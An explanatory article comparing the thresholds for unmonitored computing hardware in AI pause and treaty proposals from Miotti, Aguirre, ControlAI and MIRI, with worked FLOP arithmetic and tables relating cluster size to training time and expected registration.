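# Unmonitored computing allowances in AI pause and treaty proposals, compared with consumer hardware

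## Why pause proposals leave some computing power unmonitored, and how it is measured

A pause proposal is a plan for governments to halt or cap the development of more powerful AI systems, sometimes for decades. Under most of these plans, governments would locate the large collections of chips that companies use to build AI models, and inspectors would check what the chips are doing. Small collections are usually exempt. The unmonitored allowance is the amount of computing hardware that a person or organisation may hold without declaring it or accepting inspection. The best-known draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets the limit at the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are data-centre chips from the American company Nvidia. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),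 a Californian nonprofit.

An allowance spares gaming PCs and other ordinary machines from inspection. But consumer chips get faster, and researchers find ways to train the same model with less computing power, so an amount of hardware that is harmless today may be dangerous in ten years.

As of December 2026, no government has put such a pause into force. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement calling on the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately, but in September Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI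 and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down. President Donald Trump rejected the call two days later, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. His stated reason was that America must stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, noted that even the executive who proposed pacing concedes that a verifiable US-China limit may be out of reach. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist, but they want a text ready in case that changes.

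### Training runs and the chips they need

A modern AI model is an artificial neural network, which consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and rules for combining them with an input to produce an output. In a training run, computers pass enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the network, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and adjust the weights slightly to shrink the error. They repeat this a vast number of times. Using the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is a separate activity called inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most computing-intensive part of developing a model. The amount of computing a training run needs depends on the number of weights, the amount of data, how often the developer reuses the data,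 and the training method.

The computation used to train an AI model is usually measured by counting arithmetic steps. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros). Training runs for the leading language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

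A chip's speed is the number of floating-point operations it performs each second, written FLOP/s. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion FLOP/s, or 9.9 × 10^14. At full speed, a single H100 would need about 16,000 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money, because hardware and methods improve so quickly that a developer who starts later can do better. Fitting a run of Grok 4's size into nine months would take about 21,000 H100s at full speed, and roughly twice as many at the speeds chips reach in practice. OpenAI's GPT-4, an earlier and much smaller model, took 90 to 100 days to train, according to Lee (2025), *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. Chips must exchange results constantly while they train the same model, so developers normally put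 them close together in large data centres. The biggest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has an estimated computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

This dependence on large numbers of chips makes hardware attractive to anyone drafting a pause. Data, algorithms and trained models are information and can be copied easily, while chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues point out that large clusters use enough electricity to be detectable, that governments can deny people access to chips, and that inspectors can measure computing power. Very few firms can make the chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them, and they cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

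The argument for leaving some computing power unmonitored holds only while dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware. Sastry and colleagues list progress in algorithms and chips among the limits of their approach. Scher and colleagues say their proposed agreement would probably fail if a method other than today's neural networks succeeded with far fewer chips.

Any pause regime needs a threshold below which nobody has to declare their computing power. Small holdings are numerous, because graphics cards and small servers sit in homes, offices and laboratories, and they are hard to find. Scher and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 chips easy to locate and one with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Most small holdings are also harmless, since their owners could not train anything close to the frontier in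 a useful time. Sastry and colleagues therefore make the exclusion of small-scale and non-AI computing the first of their recommended guardrails, in part to protect privacy. They also warn that some specialised models, such as those for military use, could be dangerous despite needing little computing power. These models could be trained on hardware below the threshold, so other rules would have to cover them.

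### Limits on training and limits on hardware

A pause agreement can limit the total FLOP used in one training run, which is called a training threshold. It can also limit the hardware that someone may hold without monitoring, which in effect limits FLOP/s. A training threshold is closer to what the drafters care about, because total FLOP partly determines how capable the model will be. However, it is harder to verify, because an inspector has to know what a set of chips did over weeks or months. An inspector checking a hardware limit only has to find the chips and count them, but such a limit does not directly forbid any training run, however large.

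A simple formula connects the two:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a training run achieves. It is always below 100 percent, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Scher and colleagues use 50 percent, which they call realistic but optimistic.

Eight H100s running at 50 percent utilisation perform 8 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 4 × 10^15, operations per second. Over a year, which has about 31.6 million seconds, that comes to about 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The eight chips would take 24 years to perform that much computation, and about 4,000 years to match the training of Grok 4.

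A hardware limit thus works by making large runs too slow to be worth attempting, and Scher and colleagues rely on this effect for their own allowance. The formula also shows how this protection can fail. Doubling the number of chips or their speed halves the time a run takes. Several owners can link their machines to combine their speeds, though slow connections between sites would lower the utilisation. A sufficiently patient owner can also complete a large run without adding hardware.

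### Precision, memory and units of computing power

A chip's speed depends on how precisely it represents each number. Computers store numbers in bits, each a 0 or a 1. A 16-bit format can distinguish 65,536 values, an 8-bit format 256 and a 4-bit format 16. Epoch AI notes that formats with more bits are more precise but need more storage and computing, and that AI developers have moved towards fewer bits over time. Neural networks tolerate a lot of rounding. Major laboratories now widely use 8-bit numbers in training as well as inference, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

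A chip's peak speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so the eight chips in the example could perform 2.5 × 10^23 operations in a year if their owner trained in 8-bit. Chips built to handle 4-bit numbers typically process them about four times as fast as 16-bit numbers. Comparing chips by their advertised speeds therefore requires knowing the number of bits each speed refers to and using the same format for both chips.

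If a treaty's training threshold converted every operation to its 16-bit equivalent, a developer could switch to 8-bit operations and perform twice as many under the same cap. Scher and colleagues close this loophole by counting the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the actual number of operations.

Memory is a separate constraint. A chip can work quickly only on numbers held in its own memory, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of it. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is more than two H100s can hold. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up 50 gigabytes and fits on one. Training the same model requires several times as much memory as running it, because the software must also store information about how to adjust each weight.

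Memory bandwidth, the speed at which memory delivers its contents, also matters. Epoch AI reports that it often limits inference more than arithmetic does. A machine with plenty of memory and modest arithmetic speed may therefore run a large model reasonably well but be far too slow to train one. Scher and colleagues include both memory and operations per second in their limit, but regard operations per second as more important.

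Researchers usually compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, about 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so a chip with half that speed counts as 0.5. Scher and colleagues use this definition, while Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed and counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100s. The two methods normally agree because halving the bit length tends to double a chip's speed, but they diverge for a chip that is unusually fast or slow in one format. Epoch AI cautions that these figures are based on chips' specifications and that real performance can differ.

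Regulators often prefer another unit, Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. For the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, this is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The result is the same in 8-bit arithmetic, because the speed doubles and the bit length halves. The draft agreement uses TPP as an alternative definition of the H100-equivalent, and excludes the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros in the data. US export controls on AI chips also use TPP for their thresholds, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

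None of these units measures how well a developer uses the operations. Over time, better network designs, training methods and data reduce the FLOP needed to train a model to a given level of ability, which is called algorithmic progress. If a new method halves the FLOP required, the eight H100s still perform 1.25 × 10^23 operations in a year, but their owner can now train a model that would previously have taken 16 chips. Such a method can be developed without a large data centre. Sastry and colleagues observe that the inventors of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used about as much data and computing as was already available to others.

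If an allowance is fixed in H100-equivalents, the legal amount of hardware stays the same while the models people can train on it improve. Scher and colleagues take the historical trend to be a threefold fall each year in the FLOP needed to reach a given capability, and infer that the size of cluster needing inspection would shrink by the same factor. If the trend continued, they write, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous". They doubt that anyone could monitor those machines, and they think it would be wrong to try.

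## Earlier proposals: caps on training runs and on very large clusters, 2023 to 2025

The first pause proposals were meant to stop very large training runs and included little about small collections of chips. Most of their limits applied to total FLOP. Some also set a hardware limit, which changed greatly from one version to the next.

### The 2023 draft treaty

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Andrea Miotti, who then worked at Conjecture, an AI company in London, drafted a treaty that borrows some principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. States would prohibit anyone, civilian or military, from developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using an AI system above a "Moratorium Threshold", which starts at 10^24 FLOP. A lower "Danger Threshold" starts at 10^21 FLOP. Anyone who developed or used a system between the two would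 have to show that they were following suitable safeguards, such as information security rules, risk assessments and outside audits.

The treaty's limit was strict even for 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which was already in public use, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, twenty times the limit. The treaty makes no exception for existing models.

Miotti's proposed treaty set no limit on hardware. Each state would report "the amount and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware" to international authorities, and inspectors could verify the declared sites and detect secret ones. The treaty does not define "large", so the reporting threshold cannot be converted into a number of H100s.

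The treaty defines advanced hardware broadly enough to cover any powerful chip that could help to build a system above the Danger Threshold. At 16-bit speeds and 50 percent utilisation, a single H100 performs 10^21 operations in about 23 days. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card about a third as fast, needs ten weeks. A good gaming PC may therefore contain advanced hardware, and it is left out of the reports only because of the word "large". The treaty also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and has no rule for converting other formats, a serious gap because developers mostly train with 16 bits or fewer.

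The treaty does not mention small holders or consumer devices, but its ban on possession would still affect them. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the permitted FLOP to train, and anyone can download its weights. A copy on a home computer would be illegal under the treaty, even though that computer could never have trained the model.

The owner of a small cluster might also be able to break the ban on training without appearing in any report. At 50 percent utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes a year on 64 H100s and four years on 16. It is unclear whether a government would regard 64 chips as a large concentration. If not, it would have to rely on its own monitoring and on whistleblowers, for whom the treaty requires legal protection.

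Miotti expected the thresholds to fall. In the proposal's third article, the parties recognise that dangerous AI will need less computing over time because of algorithmic progress and other improvements, such as new prompting techniques. They would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold, and a new international agency would have the power to adjust both thresholds. The proposal sets no formula or schedule for lowering them, so supporters of each reduction would have to win agreement for it.

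### Licences for developers in *A Narrow Path*

Miotti went on to found and direct ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. In 2024 it published *A Narrow Path*, a plan in three phases. The first phase is meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, for 20 years. In the second, countries would build international institutions that can survive both geopolitical rivalry and rogue developers. The third is for developing the science of building powerful AI that stays under human control. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti described it as a plan for humanity to survive superintelligence and flourish afterwards.

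ControlAI would enforce its rules mainly through licences. In a later brief for national governments, it proposes that each country set up an independent AI regulator to license frontier developers and hold companies to strict safety rules once their models passed "certain compute thresholds and general intelligence benchmarks". That wording gives no figure that could be converted into a number of chips. The duties fall on companies that develop models, so a person who only owned hardware would have none.

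The benchmarks are a useful addition because they could catch a capable model that a better training method has kept below the FLOP threshold. But somebody has to run the tests, normally after the model has been trained, and a regulator would not know to test a model that a small group had trained in private.

ControlAI has also avoided endorsing bans on hardware. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on new data centres in the United States, partly because people could still build dangerous AI under it. They want governments to prohibit superintelligence itself. Such a law would not affect owners of gaming PCs, but inspectors would have no simple quantity to measure.

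### Aguirre's limits on training and running speed

Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, argued for limits on both the total FLOP that goes into a neural network and the speed at which the finished network runs. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. He revised the essay at least once, in a version that cites work from 2024. In 2025 he expanded it as *Keep the Future Human*, which kept both limits but set them at very different values.

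Aguirre's unusual limit on running speed was meant to let people follow and direct what an AI system does, which they cannot do if it works far faster than they can. He used leaked information about GPT-4 to estimate how fast a model must run to match human thought. GPT-4 needed about 560 trillion operations per token (a word or part of a word), and keeping up with a person takes around seven tokens a second, which gives about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or four H100s.

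In 2023 he left the exact limits open but used 10^25 FLOP for training and 10^16 FLOP/s for running as an illustration. The revision raised the training limit to 10^26 FLOP and kept the speed limit. In both versions, the speed limit also restricted unsupervised hardware. A cluster with fast internal connections that could reach that speed would need regular permission from a remote "custodian" to keep computing. About ten H100s would be enough to trigger this requirement, fewer than the 16 that Scher and colleagues chose two years later.

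Companies would also have had to register any training run above a hundredth of the training limit. In the 2023 illustration, that threshold was 10^23 FLOP, which eight H100s can perform in less than ten months. The revision raised the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, which is out of reach for someone with eight H100s.

*Keep the Future Human* is much more permissive. Aguirre proposes hard caps of 10^27 FLOP on the computing that goes into any model's output and 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which a model runs. The training cap is about twice the estimated computing used to train Grok 4. It covers the computing used to prepare data, to adjust the model after its main training, and to train any larger model from which it learned.

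Aguirre's new speed cap is 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. The US executive order on AI, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required owners to report any single data centre with that capacity and 100-gigabit networking, according to *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the American law firm Fenwick. Aguirre's cap applies to each AI system separately, so a company could own several hundred thousand H100s if it divided them among systems. Colossus 2 has about 15 times the computing speed that the cap would allow one system.

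Reporting would start well below the caps. Developers and operators would report the total FLOP and speed of every model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. At first they would send quarterly estimates, and later they would have to attach cryptographic proof to each output. A cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would also need permission from the remote supervisor, now called a "governor".

Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with roughly 1,000 H100s, or roughly 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The B200 figure assumes that each chip runs at ten times the 16-bit speed of an H100. A B200 approaches that speed in 4-bit arithmetic but not in 16-bit. An owner of 200 B200s might therefore be above or below 10^18 FLOP/s, depending on how the operations are counted. Aguirre wants a standards organisation to write the counting rules.

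By 2025 the caps also had a narrower purpose, which for Aguirre was to prevent superintelligence. He doubted that a cap would prevent roughly human-level AI unless it was quite low. For those systems he proposed legal liability, safety regulation and licensing. A developer who stayed at or below a tenth of both caps could remain under ordinary liability rules by supplying credible estimates of the model's computing.

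### How the chips would enforce a cap

Aguirre's governor, by default the company that sold the chips, would work through security features inside them. Each chip holds a secret key for signing messages, so the governor can identify it. The governor would license a certain amount of computing to each chip. Once the chip had used this up, it would stop until a new licence arrived. The governor could also limit the size of a cluster by giving each chip a list of the other chips it may communicate with.

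Apple already uses similar hardware features to lock lost and stolen devices remotely. Aguirre believes that current AI chips could support a first version, although a lasting system would require changes to later generations. The governor could track how much computing took place without access to the data or the model. Aguirre concedes that people would still object on privacy grounds, and that at the national level the scheme "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation".

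Aguirre's scheme has no separate exemption for gaming PCs, which fall outside it because they are too slow. He writes in every version that the gap between AI chips and consumer hardware is wide enough to leave most buyers largely unaffected. In 2023 he gave the example of the RTX 4090, which runs at 330 trillion FLOP/s, one-thirtieth of the 10^16 FLOP/s threshold. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take more than 1,000 years on that card.

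In the same essay, Aguirre warned that a top consumer gaming card could reach 10^16 FLOP/s in a decade or so if the cost of a given level of performance kept falling by about 30 percent a year, as it had been. The arithmetic is right, because that rate multiplies speed per dollar by 1.43 each year, and a thirtyfold gain then takes nine or ten years. *Keep the Future Human* sets the line for clusters a hundred times higher, and a single card at the same price would need more than 20 years to reach it. In that version, Aguirre dropped the prediction about gaming cards and warned instead that AI and consumer chips may overlap, and that the amount of hardware needed for powerful AI "could become uncomfortably small".

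Aguirre acknowledged in 2023 that better algorithms could also make a lower limit necessary in time. He cited a study in which the computing needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and accepted that a limit would not stay useful for very long if the most capable AI systems followed the same trend. But his plan that year gave the international agency explicit power only to raise the limit, if this was safe. The revision also let the agency lower it to compensate for better algorithms, and the 2025 version keeps that power.

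### Why a training cap needs a hardware limit

The table compares the numerical limits. Its third column gives the number of H100s that would reach the training cap in one year at 50 percent utilisation.

| Proposal | Cap on training | H100s to reach it in a year | Speed or cluster limit | Limit in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 64 | None | None |
| Aguirre, 2023 illustration | 10^25 FLOP | 640 | 10^16 FLOP/s | 10 |
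| Aguirre, revision | 10^26 FLOP | 6,400 | 10^16 FLOP/s | 10 |
| Aguirre, 2025: permission from a governor | 10^27 FLOP | 64,000 | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 |
| Aguirre, 2025: cap on running speed | 10^27 FLOP | 64,000 | 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 |

A cap on the total computation used in a training run does not affect people who never attempt a large run, and nobody has to declare a graphics card. However, the authorities learn of a forbidden run only if the developer reports it, somebody informs on the developer, or the chips record how much computation they perform.

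Reporting suits large companies, which have a lot to lose and cannot easily hide, but it is a poor safeguard against a group that intends to break the rule. Controls inside the chips do not depend on honesty in the same way, but they work only on chips that have them, and Aguirre would require a governor's permission only for large clusters with fast connections. Fenwick cites research on training across scattered machines with slower connections, including Google's DiPaCo, and warns that such methods might let developers train frontier models without triggering the rules for clusters.

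Algorithmic progress widens the gap. If governments adopted the 2025 caps and never changed them, and the computing needed for a given ability fell 2.5-fold a year, then after five years a run of 10^25 FLOP would achieve what had taken 10^27 FLOP at the start. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, just small enough not to need a governor, could complete that run in about eight months. An agency could make the run illegal by cutting the training cap a hundredfold, but to have a good chance of noticing it, the agency would also have to lower the limit for clusters.

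The US executive order already had this mismatch for one kind of model. Developers had to report any training run above 10^23 FLOP that used mainly biological sequence data. Seven H100s can perform that much computation in a year, while the order's threshold for reporting a data centre was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s.

Treaty drafters still relied on training thresholds in 2025. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the proposals made since 2023, recommends a treaty that would require oversight of AI development above a compute threshold. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed combining training thresholds with chip tracking. Their limit for unmonitored hardware, 16 H100s, is close to Aguirre's starting figure.

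## MIRI's limits: eight GPUs in the 2025 book, sixteen in the draft agreement

MIRI's leaders first suggested a smaller allowance than the 16 H100s in the draft agreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organisation that became MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) in September 2025, two months before the agreement. The book's central claim is that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. It argues that governments should gather all the computing power that could train or run more powerful AI models in places where several countries can monitor it.

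Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a low threshold for monitoring and suggested eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. GPUs, or graphics processing units, include both gaming cards and the H100. Under their proposal, it would be illegal to keep nine such chips "in your garage" without international monitoring. They did not name a model, but a reply to readers on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website gives the figure as eight H100s.

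The same reply concedes that people would lose something under this rule, but argues that a limit set too low would make it harder for a few people to make progress on interesting projects, while one set too high would result in everyone dying. The number of people affected by a low limit would be small because nine H100s cost at least $270,000 at the time. On this view, it is not worth finding out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes risky.

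This reasoning supports a low limit but not eight specifically, because the same comparison would justify four chips, one or none. To choose a number, a drafter also has to estimate how much each reduction lowers the risk, how many people it affects and whether anyone could enforce it. The November agreement includes some of these estimates.

Transformer's *Book Review* called the book's remedies draconian. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, contrasted the eight-GPU limit with the tens of thousands of GPUs used in frontier training runs. Collier wrote that more mainstream AI safety organisations see the book's position as giving up valuable work for policies that nobody could implement and that would wreck the global economy if anyone did. The economic complaint applies to the whole programme more than to the number eight. A company with 100,000 chips would be inspected whether the limit was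 eight or 800, and its losses would depend on what the inspectors then forbade.

Collier also argued that the monitoring proposal rests on a specific set of beliefs, including that a hardware shortage would hardly hold back an AI able to improve its own code. Someone who rejects that belief has less reason to want a limit as low as eight GPUs. But there are other arguments for a low limit, and Scher and colleagues base theirs mainly on calculations of how long a training run would take.

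The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also carries a draft treaty, which doubled the book's allowance to 16 H100-equivalents. A footnote to the treaty's definitions, in *Article II*, calls the book's figure a clearly safe limit and the new one "likely still safe for some time yet", so the doubling gave up some of the safety margin. Scher and colleagues kept the figure of 16 in the November agreement, a revision of that treaty, and published a conference version in July 2026.

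### The training thresholds

The hardware limit is meant to support three limits on training. The agreement bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval in advance, and smaller runs need neither approval nor a report. The agreement also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training is further training of a model that has already learned general patterns from a large body of data, for instance to make it better at following instructions or at mathematics. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training.

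The post-training ban responds to models already in circulation. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and consider it infeasible to stop people from using them because developers have published the weights of many. Miotti's treaty would have made it illegal to possess such models, but the agreement lets people keep and run them and tries only to prevent large modifications.

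Before starting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The agreement's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training, and could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

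MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains these numbers at more length. MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, and by then it may be too late. Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, either. MIRI describes the 10^24 limit as a gamble that this amount is not enough with the methods and data available when the agreement starts. A training run of that size costs about a million dollars. It is a third the size of DeepSeek-V3's and one five-hundredth the size of Grok 4's.

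MIRI deliberately set the limit well below what appeared safe. It does not think the frontier models of late 2025 were dangerous in the relevant sense, but it compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. One more specific reason was that AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. Another was that MIRI thought it plausible that AI systems would be able to carry out frontier AI research on their own within a couple of years.

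There is more direct evidence for the lower threshold. People have trained many models with about 10^22 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues report that these have so far appeared innocuous. They also expect that hobbyists would not cross this threshold by accident. But universities might cross it regularly. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, a well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of about 16 H100s. Such a cluster can perform 10^22 operations in about a week. A laboratory that wanted to train a model for a month would need the written consent of American and Chinese inspectors, although it would not have to declare its chips.

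MIRI acknowledges a second gamble, that no forbidden method developed in secret could produce superintelligence with less than 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors would see the methods used in any declared run above that amount, so a group with such a method could use it openly only in smaller runs. However, a group willing to break the rules could also conceal a larger run on unmonitored chips. Sixteen H100s perform 5 × 10^23 operations in a year, fifty times the intended threshold for supervision. The risk from secret research therefore depends on what a new method could achieve with 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP. MIRI notes that unmonitored chips remain a problem, but it worries mainly about large hidden clusters.

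### Which chips count together

A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, that exceeds 16 H100s in either total computing speed or total memory. The speed threshold is 15,824 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, equivalent to a TPP of 253,184. Every covered cluster would have to be in a facility that the government has declared and inspectors can visit. Owners would keep their chips, but if a cluster was too small to justify its own inspectors, the owner might have to move it to a larger data centre and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this a great burden, because cloud customers already work this way.

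Chips form a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between the machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on the same task.

Chips in the same place count together even if no cable connects them. Three servers with eight H100s each are a covered cluster if they are in the same building. Two such servers contain exactly 16 chips and are exempt. The bandwidth condition applies to machines in separate places joined by a fast link. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that, so ordinary users would not meet the condition by accident.

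The last condition covers machines in different cities that train one model over slow connections. It closes a loophole but is the hardest condition to enforce, because an inspector who found 12 H100s in an office could not tell from the hardware whether they were training a model with another 12 elsewhere. The agreement would also restrict research into this kind of distributed training.

The agreement does not define "physically co-located". About 50 fast gaming PCs in one student residence would together exceed 16 H100-equivalents, and they might count as co-located even though each belonged to a different person. The authors clearly do not want to inspect student residences, but the limit has no exception for separate owners. Gaming cards might be exempt, because the agreement defines "AI chips" as chips designed primarily for AI. But the definition also lists GPUs by name and adds that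 it may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. Scher and colleagues say there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, and they leave the precise definition to an annex that negotiators would write later.

The reply on the book's website is about how many chips an individual may own, whereas the agreement limits the size of a cluster. On the most natural reading, someone with ten H100s in each of two cities has two exempt holdings if the two groups have no fast link and do not work together. But the definition of a cluster also covers "any set of AI chips", and on a stricter reading, common ownership might be enough to make the two groups a set. The agreement forbids governments and owners to split up an existing cluster to escape the rules, or to move chips between sites to avoid monitoring.

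The memory condition appears in the November agreement but not in the treaty on the book's website. It subjects a cluster to monitoring if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s, even if they are much slower than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues say the condition is meant to prevent illicit distributed training. They are probably concerned that sites with slow connections can cooperate best if each holds a full copy of the model, because they then need to exchange results only occasionally. The memory at each site would then limit the size of the model. At 16 bits per weight, 1,280 gigabytes can store 640 billion weights, though the largest model a site could comfortably train would be much smaller.

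The condition makes no difference for H100s, since 17 of them exceed both limits. It matters for machines with a lot of memory but little computing speed. The text does not define "accelerator memory", so it is unclear how to count computers whose main processor and graphics chip share memory.

### Sales and newly made chips

A buyer could assemble a covered cluster from chips bought one at a time. The agreement therefore calls for governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and aggregation of AI chips, which the authors apply in their commentary to sales above one H100-equivalent. They considered registering and tracking every chip of that size but decided against it. They expected that few powerful chips would be unaccounted for once the authorities had catalogued all the covered clusters, and that whistleblowers might report a new one.

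A single gaming card is slower than an H100, so its sale would normally fall below this level. Four cards together may be faster than an H100, and the commentary does not cover how to treat a customer who buys four at once.

The agreement is much stricter about new chips. Article VI calls for international monitoring of every newly produced AI chip from the factory until it is installed in a declared facility. Taken literally, this means nobody could buy a new AI chip for an exempt cluster. The unmonitored hardware would be AI chips made before the agreement and anything the annex does not classify as an AI chip. Scher and colleagues put the typical life cycle of AI chips at only a few years. If they are right, the exempt H100s would gradually disappear, and most of the remaining unmonitored computing power would be in consumer hardware.

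This makes the missing annex more important. If it classified gaming cards as AI chips, inspectors would have to follow each new card to a declared facility, and people could not buy one for home use. If it left them out, the rules on new chips would not cover them, and only the 16-H100 limit would restrict clusters built from them. Neither result fits well with the agreement's aims, so negotiators would probably need a separate rule for consumer cards.

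### Why the authors chose sixteen

The first reason is that 16 H100s fit the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues use the H100's 8-bit speed, about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second. At 50 percent utilisation, 16 chips perform

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

At that rate, 10^22 FLOP takes about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years. The owner of an exempt cluster could therefore reach the supervision threshold, but would find it "somewhat impractical" to reach the ban threshold. MIRI adds that a two-year run would be unprecedentedly long and that somebody might detect it.

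Two years is a weaker barrier than it seems, because the nine-month limit on worthwhile runs depends on rapid progress in chips and methods, which a successful pause would slow. Someone who broke the rules in the first month of a 20-year pause could wait two years for a run to finish.

Detection is also uncertain. Because owning the chips is legal, an official who learned of a cluster of 16 H100s would have no particular reason to suspect a crime. The agreement allows international inspectors to visit a suspected site at short notice, but only if the United States and China both consent, and no more than 20 times a year in any one country. National police could make their own searches. In practice, the authorities would probably depend on an informant.

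The hardware limit does even less to enforce the post-training ban. Sixteen H100s reach the legal maximum of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. Somebody could download the weights of a model that took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and in a year train it further with five times the legal maximum. The agreement also sets its limits for each run and has no explicit rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Scher and colleagues consider it feasible to prevent large modifications of existing models, but their calculations for 16 H100s cover only the thresholds of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. For a run of 10^23 FLOP to take two years, the allowance would have to be between one and two H100s.

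Their second reason is that the limit would affect few hobbyists and consumers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues say that nobody would exceed the limit by having a few old gaming consoles at home. MIRI also says that the thresholds should exclude most household and personal use, and estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

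The price is a good guide to how many people the limit affects today. That number would grow as computers improved, unless the agreement's restrictions on chip research slowed the improvement.

Scher and colleagues also think the 16-chip allowance is "plausibly sufficient" to stop AI from becoming more capable, but only if combined with a ban on research into better training methods.

### Finding clusters near the limit

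The last reason for choosing 16 is that smaller clusters are harder to find. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues estimate how long after the agreement takes effect governments would have registered clusters of different sizes. The table compares these estimates with the time each cluster would need to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration |
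|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

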